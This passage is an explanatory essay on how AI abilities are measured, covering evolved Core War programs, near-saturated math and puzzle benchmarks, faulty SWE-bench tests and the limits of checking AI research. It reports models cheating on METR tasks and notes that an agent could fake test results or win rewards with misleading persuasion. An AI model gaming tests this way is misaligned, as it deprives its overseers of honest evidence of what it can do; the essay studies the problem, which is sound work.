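When Kumar and colleagues evolved programs against a single human-written opponent each, the average program beat or drew with 27.9% of a set of 294 human programs. Evolving against a growing list of earlier winners produced programs that beat or drew with more of the human programs in later rounds, and one of the best beat 80% of them. Evolving against ten past winners instead of one reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

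Separate runs produced Core War programs that performed increasingly alike, although their code stayed different. This convergence is useful for making a strong player, but we would not expect it from evolution that keeps producing new kinds of behaviour. Core War also has few exploits, because crashing an opponent with an unexpected trick is a fair way to win. The same freedom would be useless in programming, because an agent that fakes its test results has not written better code.

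### Scores at the top of the scale

By late 2026, few tests were still difficult for the strongest systems. QbitAI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of the hardest group of problems in FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. In July 2025, the best system had solved about 5% of an earlier version of that group. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

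Such systems do far more than approach a light, but whether they have human-level intelligence is disputed. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had reached general intelligence, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the idea. A high test score shows general ability only if the test can't be passed in a narrower way, and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose to 99.9% when it ran with software features that OpenAI had designed for managing long tasks.

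Programming tests have had more basic faults. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used to measure fitness in the Darwin Gödel Machine. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 82 (59.4% of those examined, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of the problems had also appeared in models' training data. These faults barely affected the ranking when most programs failed most of the tests, but the score of a system that can solve nearly everything else may depend mainly on whether it remembers a problem or guesses what a faulty test requires.

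Cheating can make a score almost meaningless. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. Its set of tasks was already unreliable above 16 hours, so the upper figure is weak evidence of the model's ability. If the same tasks had been used as a fitness function, the scoring of cheating would have determined which agents reproduced.

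These failures are harder to repair than those of Sims's falling towers. An expert may have to read a program to find out whether it has really solved a difficult problem, and a more capable system can produce more work than experts have time to check.

### Where nobody can check the answer

Google Research's *AI as a research partner* explains that a mathematical discovery by AI needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert to confirm it. Many of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. A training system could automatically reward results with Lean proofs, but rewarding the others would require many hours of an expert's time for each paper.

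Research with no single correct answer is even harder. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they fit what we would expect from the rewards, because a computer can check whether code runs much more easily than it can judge whether an experiment answers an interesting question.

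The division isn't complete, because systems have also become good at some tasks with no correct answer. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. An experimenter can measure whether an argument changes people's minds or gets them to give money, even though nobody has a formula for a good argument. A developer could use the same measurement as a reward, although it would reward a misleading argument as much as a sound one.

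It is hard to tell how much faster AI systems have improved at tasks with checkable answers, because researchers use the same checks to measure progress. A system that improved greatly at choosing research questions might show little gain on any existing test. Other abilities may have improved more slowly not only because they are hard to score, but also because developers have commercial reasons to concentrate on programming.
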